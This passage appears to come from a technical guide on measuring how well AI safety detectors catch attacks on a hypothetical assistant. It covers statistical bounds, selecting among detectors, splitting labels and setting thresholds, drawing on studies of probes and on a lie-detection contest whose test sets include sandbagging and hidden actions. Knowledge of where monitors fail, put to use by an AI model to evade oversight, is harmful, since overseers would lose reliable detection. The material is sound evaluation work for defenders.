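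(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the team sees no false alarms in 300 harmless conversations, it can be 95% confident that the FPR is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. At the invented assistant's scale, an FPR of 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms a day, compared with 1,000 at 0.1%.

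For Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which flagged none of an estimated 80 harmless test prompts, the bound is about 3.7%.

A detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 3,000 conversations. The team can plan for this by using a larger sample, because one false alarm in about 4,700 conversations also supports an upper bound of 0.1%.

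To estimate a detector's false-alarm rate on thousands of random conversations, people need to read only the flagged ones, because only a flagged conversation can be a false alarm. The unflagged ones can all be counted as harmless. They may include an attack or two, but at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 this hardly changes the number of harmless conversations.

### Attacks that share a template

These calculations all assume the examples are independent. Suppose the hypothetical experts wrote ten templates and made five variants of each by changing the target and the software. If the probe misses one variant, it will probably miss others from the same template, so the 50 attacks provide less information than 50 unrelated ones.

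The loss depends on the correlation r between the results for two variants of the same template. Write σ² for the variance of a single result (caught or missed). The average of m results from one template then has the variance

(1/m²) · ( m·σ² + m(m − 1)·r·σ² ) = (σ²/m) · (1 + (m − 1)r)

The first term in the brackets comes from the m individual results, and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. If the results were independent, the variance would be σ²/m, so the correlation within a template multiplies it by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the 50 attacks give about as much information as 50/3 ≈ 16.7 independent ones. Using 16.7 instead of 50 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 79–96% to 68–97%.

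At a TPR of 90% and a correlation of 0.5, a probe that has missed one variant of a template has a 55% chance of missing another, compared with 10% if the results were independent.

The pattern of misses gives some indication of the correlation. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

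Here s_ic is 1 if the probe catches variant i of template c and 0 if it doesn't, and s̄ is the overall TPR. Ignoring the templates gives a standard error of 4.2 points. If four of the five misses come from one template and the fifth from another, the clustered standard error is 7.6 points, which is a design effect of 3.2. If each miss comes from a different template, the clustered standard error is 3.2 points.

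Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on existing benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test with about three questions per passage, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger.

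*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the effect of using fewer templates by repeatedly drawing evaluation sets from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems built from templates. When each set had 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When each set had ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the target score only 51% of the time.

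The correlation within a template was 0.74. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical correlation within a repository was about 0.04. These figures come from tests of problem-solving, and attack templates might give different values, so the invented team's 0.5 is a guess, and the team should also try other values.

More variants of the same templates hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size from K templates approaches K/r, so ten templates with a correlation of 0.5 can never provide an effective sample of more than 20 attacks. If the experts have time for 50 more attacks, five more variants of each existing template would raise the effective sample from 17 to 18, while ten new templates with five variants each would raise it to 33.

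Harmless conversations can be correlated too. Some of the assistant's traffic comes from programs that send nearly identical requests, and if the probe flags one such request, it may flag hundreds. The 3,000 conversations used for the rule of three should therefore come from many different users and programs.

### What a few sources reveal about a new one

Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for his Llama probe's pooled AUROC under LODO. This interval measures uncertainty in the pooled score. It doesn't show how much performance varies between datasets, and accuracy on single held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%.

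The narrow interval is calculated as if the 105,034 prompts were independent draws. It estimates how much the AUROC would change if someone collected another 105,000 prompts from the same 17 datasets in the same proportions. The wide range gives an idea of how performance might change on a dataset new to the probe, which is much closer to what the invented team needs to know about its traffic.

The US standards agency NIST warns in its *New Report* that common analyses of benchmarks may confuse different notions of performance. Gleb's *Why AI benchmarks don't prove real world reliability* describes the two that NIST separates as benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of test items, and generalised accuracy, over a broader population of similar tasks. For a safety detector, evaluators must also decide what "similar" means, because the population could be more prompts from known sources or prompts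 from new ones.

The endpoints of Fomin's wide range also measure different things: 42.8% is a TPR, on HarmBench, while 99.6% is one minus the FPR on a dataset of ordinary instructions. A fairer comparison uses only the six datasets in which every prompt is malicious:

| Held-out dataset | Prompts | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 42.8% |
| yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 55.8% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 71.4% |
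| Mosscap | 10,114 | 79.4% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 90.8% |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 98.9% |

These differences are too large to be explained by the limited number of examples in each dataset. Even for HarmBench, the smallest dataset, the Wilson interval is only 38% to 48%. Uncertainty about the score on a new dataset comes almost entirely from having tested only six datasets.

If a new dataset is as likely to be difficult as any of the K already tested, each of the K + 1 datasets is equally likely to have the lowest TPR, so the new one has a 1/(K + 1) chance of being the worst. The lowest TPR among the six datasets above is 42.8%, so there is a one in seven chance that the TPR on a new dataset would be lower than that. Reducing the chance of a new low to 5% would take 19 tested datasets, however many prompts each contains.

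The invented team's lowest TPR on its three held-out datasets with harmful prompts was 58%. By the same argument, there is a one in four chance that the TPR on real traffic is below 58%. The true chance is probably higher, because the traffic differs from the public datasets more than those datasets differ from each other.

### Resampling whole sources

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test data itself. To allow for differences between sources, the evaluator draws whole sources instead of single examples:

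1. Compute the detector's TPR on each of the K sources.
2. Draw K sources at random, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the TPRs of the drawn sources.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

The average TPR across the six malicious datasets is 73%. Resampling single prompts within each dataset gives an interval of about 72% to 74%, while resampling whole datasets gives about 57% to 88%. Both intervals are for the average across datasets, so the TPR on one new dataset could easily fall outside them.

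The average in step 3 gives each source equal weight. If the evaluator pools the prompts instead, LLMail and Mosscap make up 87% of the total and largely determine the result. Pooling makes sense only if the deployment traffic has roughly the same proportions.

With few sources, even this bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. In Qiu's experiments, 95% intervals from resampling templates contained the target 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% of the time with 10. For the programming tasks, intervals from resampling repositories contained the target 53% of the time with two repositories. With only one repository they never did, because every draw returns the same repository.

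Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the mathematics problems drawn from 50 or fewer templates, these intervals contained the target 93% to 98% of the time. He recommends estimating the correlation from at least 15 sources. The invented team could estimate it from public attacks built from templates, though the correlation may differ between detectors and between kinds of attack.

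The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a source. If four experts wrote the ten templates, attacks by the same expert may resemble each other even across different templates, and another test would probably use other experts. Grouping by expert would then reflect the uncertainty better, but four groups are too few for a reliable bootstrap. The team can instead report the TPR for each expert separately and bring in more writers for the next test.

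### Comparing two detectors on the same attacks

The invented team is also considering a fine-tuned guard model, which catches 38 of the 50 attacks, or 76%, 14 points below the probe. If the two detectors had faced different sets of 50 attacks, the simple formula would give an interval for the difference of about −1 to 28 points, so the probe's lead could be due to chance.

But both detectors ran on the same attacks, and some attacks are hard for any detector. Comparing the results attack by attack removes much of that variation:

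| | Guard model catches | Guard model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe catches | 37 | 8 |
| Probe misses | 1 | 4 |

The 41 attacks on which the detectors agree don't show which is better. Of the nine on which they disagree, the probe gets eight right. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 20/512, or 3.9%. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and the result is fairly good evidence that the probe is better on attacks of this sort.

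To put an interval on the difference, write b and c for the numbers of attacks that only one detector catches. The standard error is

(1/n) · √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) = (1/50) · √(9 − 49/50) ≈ 5.7 points

compared with 7.4 points for separate sets of attacks. The resulting interval is about 3 to 25 points. Miller calls this reduction "free", since it needs no new data. Bowyer and colleagues, however, found that simple paired intervals also contain the true difference too rarely when n is small, so they recommend a Bayesian version that models the correlation between the two detectors.

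Shared templates also weaken the comparison. If the probe's eight wins all come from two templates, the team has seen it win on only two kinds of attack. If the detectors were equally good, one of them would win on both kinds half the time by chance. The test also assumes that the team chose these two detectors before seeing their scores. If the team instead picked the best of 20 candidates, that detector will tend to look better than it is.

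The same method works for comparing one detector's results on the short and long versions of the team's 50 attacks. Here b is the number of attacks the detector catches only in the short form, and c is the number it catches only in the long form.

### How many examples common claims need

The table gives approximate sample sizes for 95% confidence. The last column assumes that examples come in related groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, which triples the required sample sizes.

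| Claim | Independent examples | In related groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| FPR is below 1% | 300 harmless, no false alarms | 900 |
| FPR is below 0.1% | 3,000 harmless, no false alarms | 9,000 |
| FPR is below 0.1% | 4,700 harmless, one false alarm | 14,000 |
| TPR is above 90% | 29 attacks, none missed | 90 |
| TPR is above 95% | 59 attacks, none missed | 180 |
| TPR is about 90%, give or take 10 points | 37 attacks | 110 |
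| TPR is about 90%, give or take 5 points | 140 attacks | 420 |
| TPR is about 90%, give or take 2 points | 870 attacks | 2,600 |
| One detector catches 10 points more than another | 110 attacks | 330 |
| One detector catches 5 points more than another | 460 attacks | 1,400 |

The last two rows use Miller's formula for paired comparisons, assuming that the detectors disagree on 15% of attacks and that the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In Miller's own example, which compares two language models with continuous scores, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions.

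Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem, because models that predict illness need testing on new patients, few of whom may fall ill. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes, drawn repeatedly from a large set of real data. They recommend at least 100 events (patients with the outcome the model predicts), and ideally 200 or more. For a safety detector, the events are attacks. At a measured TPR of 90%, the interval is 83% to 94% with 100 independent attacks and 85% to 93% with 200.

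Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point. They prefer to choose an acceptable interval width and calculate the sample size from it, because the required size depends on the measure. For a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate, they needed 347 patients, including 149 who deteriorated, to estimate the AUROC with an interval 0.1 wide. To check whether the predicted probabilities were accurate across the whole range, they needed 949, including 408 who deteriorated. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, extend this approach to models that classify cases by a threshold, as safety detectors do.

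With 50 attacks, the invented team could claim a TPR above 90% only if the probe missed at most one and the attacks were independent. Since it missed five, the team should report 45 out of 50 with the interval of 68% to 97%, and explain that the interval assumes a correlation of 0.5 within templates. If the launch depends on a TPR of at least 80%, this result doesn't establish whether the probe meets that threshold, and the most useful next step is to collect attacks from new templates by new writers.

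## Dividing scarce deployment labels between training, selection and testing

A team can use a labelled conversation from deployment to train the detector, to select a design and a threshold, or to test the result, but a conversation used for training or selection can't then test the detector properly. Training adjusts the detector's weights until it gets the training conversations right, so success on them is weak evidence about the next conversation. Selection has a similar but milder effect, because a team that compares several detectors on 100 conversations keeps the one that happens to suit those 100. In both cases the detector f depends on the test examples, so its average loss on them is no longer an unbiased estimate of R_deploy.

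The hypothetical team therefore has to divide its 1,000 labels before anyone looks at them. More training labels should improve the detector, and more test labels give a more precise estimate of its performance.

### What 32 deployment examples did for a probe

The high-stakes study by McKenzie and colleagues measured how well probes transfer to new kinds of data, and then how much a few labels from the new data help. The training data were GPT-4o's synthetic messages, 99 tokens long on average. The test data came from six outside datasets:

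| Dataset | Content | Average tokens | Development examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | 276 | 1,028 | 2,984 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations with tool use | 804 | 328 | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 785 | 278 | 604 |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 328 | 274 | 86 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 | none | 540 |
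| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful answers | 23 | none | 1,513 |

The researchers used the development examples to compare designs. The Mental Health and Aya Redteaming datasets had no development examples, so they are the best test of how the probes handle data that nobody tuned them for.

Probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages but averaged about 0.916 across the six test sets, which leave out borderline cases. It was 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. The probes did worse than nearly all the language-model classifiers on Mental Health, partly because they flagged short remarks such as "What's the schedule?". On ToolACE, they missed cases where the stakes depended on the setting. For example, looking up a stock price is routine unless an agent is supplying prices for live trading.

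Differences in vocabulary did not predict these results well. Of the six datasets, Aya Redteaming had word frequencies closest to those of the training data, yet the probes scored lower on it than on HH-RLHF. A more likely reason for the lower score is that the Aya labels were harder to agree on. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's label on 75% of the Aya examples they checked, compared with 89% for HH-RLHF.

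McKenzie and colleagues then took a probe trained on the synthetic messages and trained it for 20 more passes on a small random sample of development examples, half of them high-stakes. For comparison, they trained a second probe on only that sample. They ran each version five times and averaged the AUROC over the datasets with development examples.

Adding 32 deployment examples already improved the probe. With more, it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which had been slightly ahead on the six test sets (0.929 against 0.916). The synthetic data helped greatly when deployment examples were few, and still helped a little when the probe had 256 of them. Training on the two kinds of data in turn worked slightly better than mixing them in a single round. The comparison with Llama slightly favours the probe, because the prompted model used the development examples only to choose among four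 wordings of its prompt.

Thirty-two examples are far too few to teach a probe with thousands of weights what "high-stakes" means. The probe had probably learned most of that from the synthetic messages, and the new examples corrected it where the new data differed from them. Later examples mostly repeat earlier corrections, so each additional label helps less.

Test labels have diminishing returns too. The width of a confidence interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so moving 32 labels out of a test set of 1,000 makes the interval less than 2% wider. Using the first few dozen labels for training is therefore usually worthwhile.

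### Training on deployment data that contain no attacks

The invented team can't copy this experiment directly. Half of those 32 examples were positive, but the conversations the team labels for training will almost certainly all be harmless.

Harmless examples can still help. Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector missed far fewer cases in language model logs after they added harmless texts from those logs to its training data. But if every real conversation in the training data is harmless and every attack comes from a public dataset, the detector can learn to treat anything resembling the assistant's own traffic as safe. It would then miss real attacks, and the 50 expert-written attacks might not reveal the problem, because they don't look much like ordinary traffic either. The team can counter this by pasting public attack requests into some of the real conversations, so that harmless and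 harmful examples both appear in that format.

It could also train on some of the expert-written attacks, but that would make the TPR estimate less precise. The 50 attacks come from ten templates. Training on three of the templates would leave 35 attacks for testing, and at a measured TPR of 90% the interval would widen from 68–97% to about 62–98%.

### Three ways to choose between detectors

A team usually trains several candidates that differ in design, layer or training data, and keeps one. There are three common ways to choose:

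| Keep the candidate that does best on | Deployment labels used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training sources | None | Shortcuts work on these data too |
| A source left out of training | None | The source may not resemble deployment |
| Labelled data from deployment | Some | The labels can no longer test the winner |

These strategies come from research on domain generalisation, in which a model trains on several domains and must work on one it has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) is a standard paper in that field, and Fomin cites it for the practice of leaving out one domain at a time. Researchers in the field treat the third strategy as a kind of cheating, since the test domain is supposed to be unknown. A company that can label its own traffic can use that strategy, provided it selects on one set of conversations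 and tests on another.

Held-back training data often can't separate the candidates at all, as with Fomin's four language models, which differed clearly only under LODO.

McKenzie and colleagues used two of the strategies. They chose the layer by cross-validation on synthetic messages, and the probe design by its average AUROC on the development examples. An attention probe had the highest average. On the test sets, a design that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens did slightly better, but the difference was so small that the choice hardly mattered.

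Another of the researchers' choices may have mattered more. When they fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B as a classifier, they adjusted how many batches it processed before each update. One value gave much better results than another on the development examples, mostly because AUROC on ToolACE rose from below 0.7 to around 0.9. The resulting classifier matched a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the four datasets with development examples but did worse on the other two. The researchers suspect that they hadn't tuned it enough, but the tuning could also have suited the four datasets and not carried over to the other two.

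### Why the best of 20 looks better than it is

Suppose the invented team trains 20 detectors that are all equally good, each with a true TPR of 90%, and tests them on 50 independent attacks. The probability that any one of them catches at least 49 is

0.9^50 + 50 · 0.1 · 0.9^49 ≈ 0.034

If their results are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.034)^20 ≈ 0.50

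Half the time, the team would find at least one detector with a measured TPR of at least 98%. The best of the 20 would catch an average of 48.5 of the 50 attacks, or 97%, but would average 90% on 50 new attacks.

The size of the error depends on the number of candidates and the standard error of each score. For independent, roughly normal scores, the best of two is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, the best of 20 by 1.87, and the best of 100 by 2.5. With 500 attacks instead of 50, the standard error would fall from 4.2 to 1.3 points, and the best of 20 would score about 92.5%.

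In practice the error is often smaller, because detectors tested on the same attacks tend to miss the same ones. If all 20 missed the same attacks, they would have the same score and choosing between them would add no error. When candidates differ in quality, selection also finds a better detector. The winner's score then reflects both real improvement and luck, and only fresh data can separate the two.

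The hypothetical team already used its 50 attacks for selection when it compared its probe with a guard model. Choosing between only two candidates inflates the probe's 90% score by at most about 2.4 points on average, which is small compared with the other uncertainty. If the team then compared 20 versions of the probe on the same attacks, it would need new attacks for the final test.

### Seeds and designs in the Gemini study

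Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs 100 times with different seeds, which set the random starting weights. For each design, they kept the probe with the lowest weighted loss on the validation data and then calculated its loss on the test data. Choosing the best of 100 seeds makes the validation loss look too good, but it doesn't bias the test loss, because the test data weren't used to choose the seed.

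The difference between the validation and test distributions also helps. If both sets had contained the same kind of short prompts, a seed that suited the quirks of those prompts would have done well on both.

Picking the best seed instead of the median one lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across designs. The median reduction was only 0.003, so a few designs with unstable results account for much of the average. Changing the design had a larger effect. With the median seed, the test loss was 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over tokens and 0.025 for the best design. That reduction of 0.039 is 13 times the median reduction from choosing a seed and about five times the mean. Some designs did much worse than the linear probe, mainly because they flagged a lot of long harmless traffic.

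For many designs, the best seed on the test data did much better than the one the researchers had chosen. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might have helped them get closer to it. That is plausible, since their validation data contained only short prompts and couldn't be used to tell which seeds handle long ones. But the low loss of the best of 100 seeds on the test data is partly luck, so the researchers might not have found a seed that good even with ideal validation data.

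To compare designs fairly, the researchers repeated the selection procedure many times. Each time, they drew 100 seeds at random from those they had already trained, kept the one that did best on validation, and recorded its test loss. Their selected probe beat the simple linear probe in every repetition, but it beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search program, in only 51%, so those two are effectively tied. The repetitions capture variation from the choice of seeds but not from the choice of test prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger than these results show.

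These results suggest that a team with few labels is better off comparing a few clearly different designs than many near-copies of one. Near-copies differ little in quality, so the lead of the highest-scoring one is more likely to be luck.

### Rankings that change with the data

A comparison on one model or dataset may not hold on another. Fomin trained probes on raw activations and on features from a sparse autoencoder, and compared their average accuracy under LODO, weighted by the size of each dataset:

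| Language model | Raw activations | Sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

A team that read only the Llama result would choose raw activations for a detector on Gemma and lose about eight points of accuracy. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so part of the Gemma difference could come from a poor threshold rather than from worse ranking of the prompts. On Llama, raw activations also had the higher AUROC (0.912 versus 0.838).

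Even the Llama result depends on how the datasets are weighted. The sparse-autoencoder features were more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets. They were less accurate overall mainly because of BIPIA, where they scored 26.1% and the other method scored 63.1%. BIPIA is the largest dataset, with 15,000 of the 105,034 prompts, and accounts for more than five points of the 7.3-point gap between the two averages. In a deployment with little text of that kind, the gap would be much smaller.

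The effects of smaller design choices can also reverse between datasets. When Fomin read the Llama activations four tokens later, detection fell sharply on LLMail but rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench. An evaluator with only one of these datasets would choose the wrong token position for the other.

The amount of training data can also change how detector designs rank. In the high-stakes study, a probe that averages over tokens did best when the designs were trained on small datasets, but more complex designs overtook it when trained on more examples. A team should therefore compare designs using the same amount of training data that the final detector will have.

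### The Aletheia contest

Public contests are a good place to look for selection errors because many teams can repeatedly test detectors on the same validation data. In Cadenza Labs' contest *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), teams built detectors for lies by language models and were ranked at the end by average AUROC on hidden test datasets. During July 2026, teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes and see its score on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus.

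According to EleutherAI (2026), a research organisation that took part, 19 teams submitted detectors. EleutherAI led for most of the month, but a team called SAIN overtook it on the last day. SAIN reached an AUROC of about 0.97 against EleutherAI's 0.945 for detectors with access to the models' activations, and about 0.95 against 0.926 for detectors without that access.

These ranks changed on the validation data as one team improved its detector. They don't show whether the ranks changed again on the final data, because EleutherAI published its account before the organisers announced the final placements. SAIN made many small changes on the last day. Its lead could reflect a better method, some fitting to the leaderboard, or both.

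The contest shows that small differences on a leaderboard mean little. Each validation dataset had 400 examples for each of three families of models. If half were lies, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.011 on one such set and 0.005 on the average of all six sets. EleutherAI noticed that two of its submissions could differ by a few thousandths on the leaderboard but behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. It then assembled 28 test sets with 6,168 examples rather than pursue further small gains. These sets covered behaviours such as sandbagging, keeping secrets and hiding actions in tasks with tools.

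EleutherAI's probes provide clearer evidence that selection can fail under distribution shift. EleutherAI trained more than ten, mostly on labelled data from the organisers. The probes often did well on those data but then performed no better than chance on the leaderboard, or even scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The organisers' examples had little variety. Of the 23 development datasets EleutherAI lists, 21 contain short false statements of fact and the other two contain comically exaggerated ones.

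The choice of measure could also change the ranking, and so which probe would be selected, even when the differences were small. The leaderboard used balanced accuracy for the first three weeks, and on that measure one of the organisers' baseline probes beat another by 0.555 to 0.538. On AUROC, which replaced it, the second probe led by 0.644 to 0.632.

### A split for the invented team

The invented team uses 200 of its labelled conversations for training and selection and 800 for testing. It proceeds as follows:

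1. Draw 1,000 conversations from recent traffic and assign them to the two groups before labelling, keeping all conversations from the same user or program together.
2. Give the 800 test labels to someone who isn't working on the detector.
3. Train up to five clearly different candidates on the public prompts and 100 of the 200 conversations, with public attacks pasted into some of them.
4. Choose a candidate by its TPR on public datasets left out of training and its FPR on the other 100 conversations.
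5. Use those 100 conversations to set a provisional threshold, refine it with unlabelled traffic, and then freeze the detector.
6. Run the frozen detector once on the 800 conversations and the 50 expert-written attacks, and report the FPR and TPR with their intervals.

Step 5 uses conversations that the detector didn't train on because training lowers the scores of the harmless examples in the training set. A threshold based on those scores would be too low and cause too many false alarms in deployment.

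The test set gets most of the labels because it takes many harmless conversations to establish a low FPR. If the detector flags none of the 800, the team can be 95% confident that the FPR is below about 0.37%. Testing on all 1,000 would have lowered that bound only to 0.30%, but reversing the split and testing on 200 would have raised it to 1.5%. At the assistant's scale, the upper bound on false alarms would then be about 15,000 a day instead of 3,700.

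Reading only flagged conversations would measure one detector's FPR more precisely, but those labels would be of little use for testing another detector. Labels from 800 randomly chosen conversations can be used to test any detector, which the team will need to do when the language model changes in two months.

If the test goes badly and the team changes the detector in response, a second test on the same 800 conversations will be too favourable, because they have now helped with selection. The team can avoid this by keeping 300 of them back for a second test. If the first test, on the other 500, produced no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 0.6%.

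### Cross-fitting when there are too few labels to split

A team with only 100 labelled examples can't spare 80 of them for testing. Cross-fitting lets it use every example for both training and testing, though never in the same detector. The invented team could use this to train on its expert-written attacks without giving any up:

1. Divide the ten attack templates into five parts of two templates each, so that each part contains ten attacks.
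2. Set one part aside and use the other 40 attacks for training, choosing settings and setting the threshold.
3. Run the resulting detector on the ten attacks in the remaining part and record which ones it flags.
4. Repeat this for each part and add up the results.

Suppose the five detectors catch 9, 8, 10, 7 and 9 of their ten attacks. Together they catch 43 out of 50, a TPR of 86%, and each attack is judged by a detector trained without that attack or its template. As with LODO, the team should avoid pooling raw scores from the separate detectors. If the team also trains on harmless conversations, those need to be held out in the same way.

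The team has to make every choice inside step 2. If it runs the whole procedure for 20 designs and reports the highest total, it is again picking the best of 20 by their test results. To compare designs, it has to divide the 40 attacks again, choose a design using only those 40, and then test that design on the remaining ten.

As with LODO, the result describes the method of building a detector. The team would train the detector it launches on all 50 attacks, so that detector will probably be slightly better. Because the five versions share most of their training data, their errors are correlated, and an ordinary confidence interval will be somewhat too narrow even after allowing for templates.

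Cross-fitting can't add variety that the data lack. The same four experts wrote all ten templates, so a detector trained on eight templates can recognise the experts' style in the other two. Splitting the data into four parts, one for each expert, would test the detector on an unfamiliar writer. The team should also include the experts' 50 harmless conversations in training, so that their style no longer predicts an attack.

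## Setting the threshold and reporting errors at deployment rates

After choosing a detector, the hypothetical team has to set its threshold, which determines how many of the day's 100 attacks the detector catches and how many of the other 999,900 conversations it wrongly flags. A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still have no threshold at which both numbers are acceptable.

### What AUROC leaves out

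The ROC curve plots a detector's TPR against its FPR as the threshold falls, and AUROC is the area under it. FPRs between 0% and 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught no attacks until its FPR reached 1% could still have an AUROC of 0.99. For the invented assistant, an FPR of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day, so nearly all of the area may come from thresholds that the team would never use.

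A simple model gives an idea of what to expect. If the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow two bell curves of the same width, then

TPR = Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This gives the following TPRs:

| AUROC | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
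| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |

In the high-stakes study, the probe's average AUROC of 0.916 corresponds to a TPR of about 35% at an FPR of 1%. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained actually caught 43% of positives at that FPR, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. These rates are normal for AUROCs of that size, but lower than someone who had read only the AUROCs would expect.

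AUROC can also rank detectors in the wrong order. A prompted Llama-3.1-8B had a lower average AUROC than the probe (0.877 against 0.916) but caught more high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language-model classifiers could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

### Flags, precision and reviewers

If π is the prevalence of attacks, then

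precision = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

For the invented assistant, π is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the detector catches 90 of the 100 daily attacks, and reviewers need two minutes for each flagged conversation and can read for seven hours a day:

| FPR | False alarms a day | Flags a day | Precision | Reading time a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,090 | 0.9% | 336 hours | 48 |
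| 0.5% | 5,000 | 5,090 | 1.8% | 170 hours | 24 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% | 36 hours | 5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 190 | 47% | 6 hours | 1 |

The table keeps the TPR at 90% to isolate the effect of false alarms. In practice, a stricter threshold would also catch fewer attacks.

Precision here depends much more on the FPR than on the TPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, catching all 100 attacks instead of 90 would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 15%.

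A precision of 8.3% may still be useful. The 1,090 flagged conversations contain 90 attacks, while 1,090 random ones would contain about 0.1. Whether this precision is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Blocking 1,000 innocent users a day is a serious problem, but running a second automatic check on 1,000 conversations takes little compute.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter could reasonably have an FPR of 20% to 40%. At that rate, the invented assistant would send 200,000 to 400,000 harmless conversations a day to its prompted classifier, saving at most 80% of the cost of running the classifier on every conversation. With a first-stage FPR of 1%, the classifier would receive about 10,000 harmless conversations a day. If it blocked 2% of those and 95% of the attacks it received, and the first stage had a TPR of 90%, the whole system would have an FPR of 1%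 × 2% = 0.02% and a TPR of 90% × 95% = 85.5%. The team has to measure the classifier's 2% and 95% rates on conversations that the first stage flagged.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system accepts a prompt below the lower threshold, flags it above the upper one, and sends anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

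### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

Many detectors give a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, and 0.5 may seem a natural threshold. But even a well-calibrated score is a probability only at the prevalence of the training data. Under label shift, where only the prevalence changes, the evaluator can correct for this:

deployment odds = training odds · [ π_deploy / (1 − π_deploy) ] / [ π_train / (1 − π_train) ]

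If half the training prompts were harmful, a score of 0.99 means the odds that a prompt is harmful are 99 to 1. In the invented assistant's traffic, the odds become 99 to 9,999, so a conversation with that score has about a 1% chance of being an attack. The team would have to set the threshold at 0.9999 to flag only conversations that are more likely than not to be attacks.

This correction fails if the inputs within each class also change. McKenzie and colleagues used balanced test sets, but the relation between a probe's score and the actual share of high-stakes cases still differed between datasets. The scores were too low on most of them.

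Choosing the threshold with the best F1 on a test set causes another problem, because F1 also depends on prevalence. On Fomin's pooled data, 47% of which are malicious, F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.01, where it was 0.848, compared with 0.793 at 0.5. A threshold chosen this way could cause far too many false alarms in deployment. On a hypothetical balanced test set, a TPR of 99% with an FPR of 10% gives an F1 of 0.95, while a TPR of 85% with an FPR of 0.1% gives 0.92. In the assistant's traffic, the setting with the higher F1 would cause 100,000 false alarms a day, and the other would cause 1,000.

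Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short validation prompts and then applied it to four types of harmless test data. These are the shares flagged by five of their detectors:

| Detector | Short ordinary traffic | Long ordinary traffic | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 19.67% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 5.37% | 6.56% |
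| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| Moving-average probe | 1.01% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 75.41% |
| Highest-token probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 6.04% | 9.84% |

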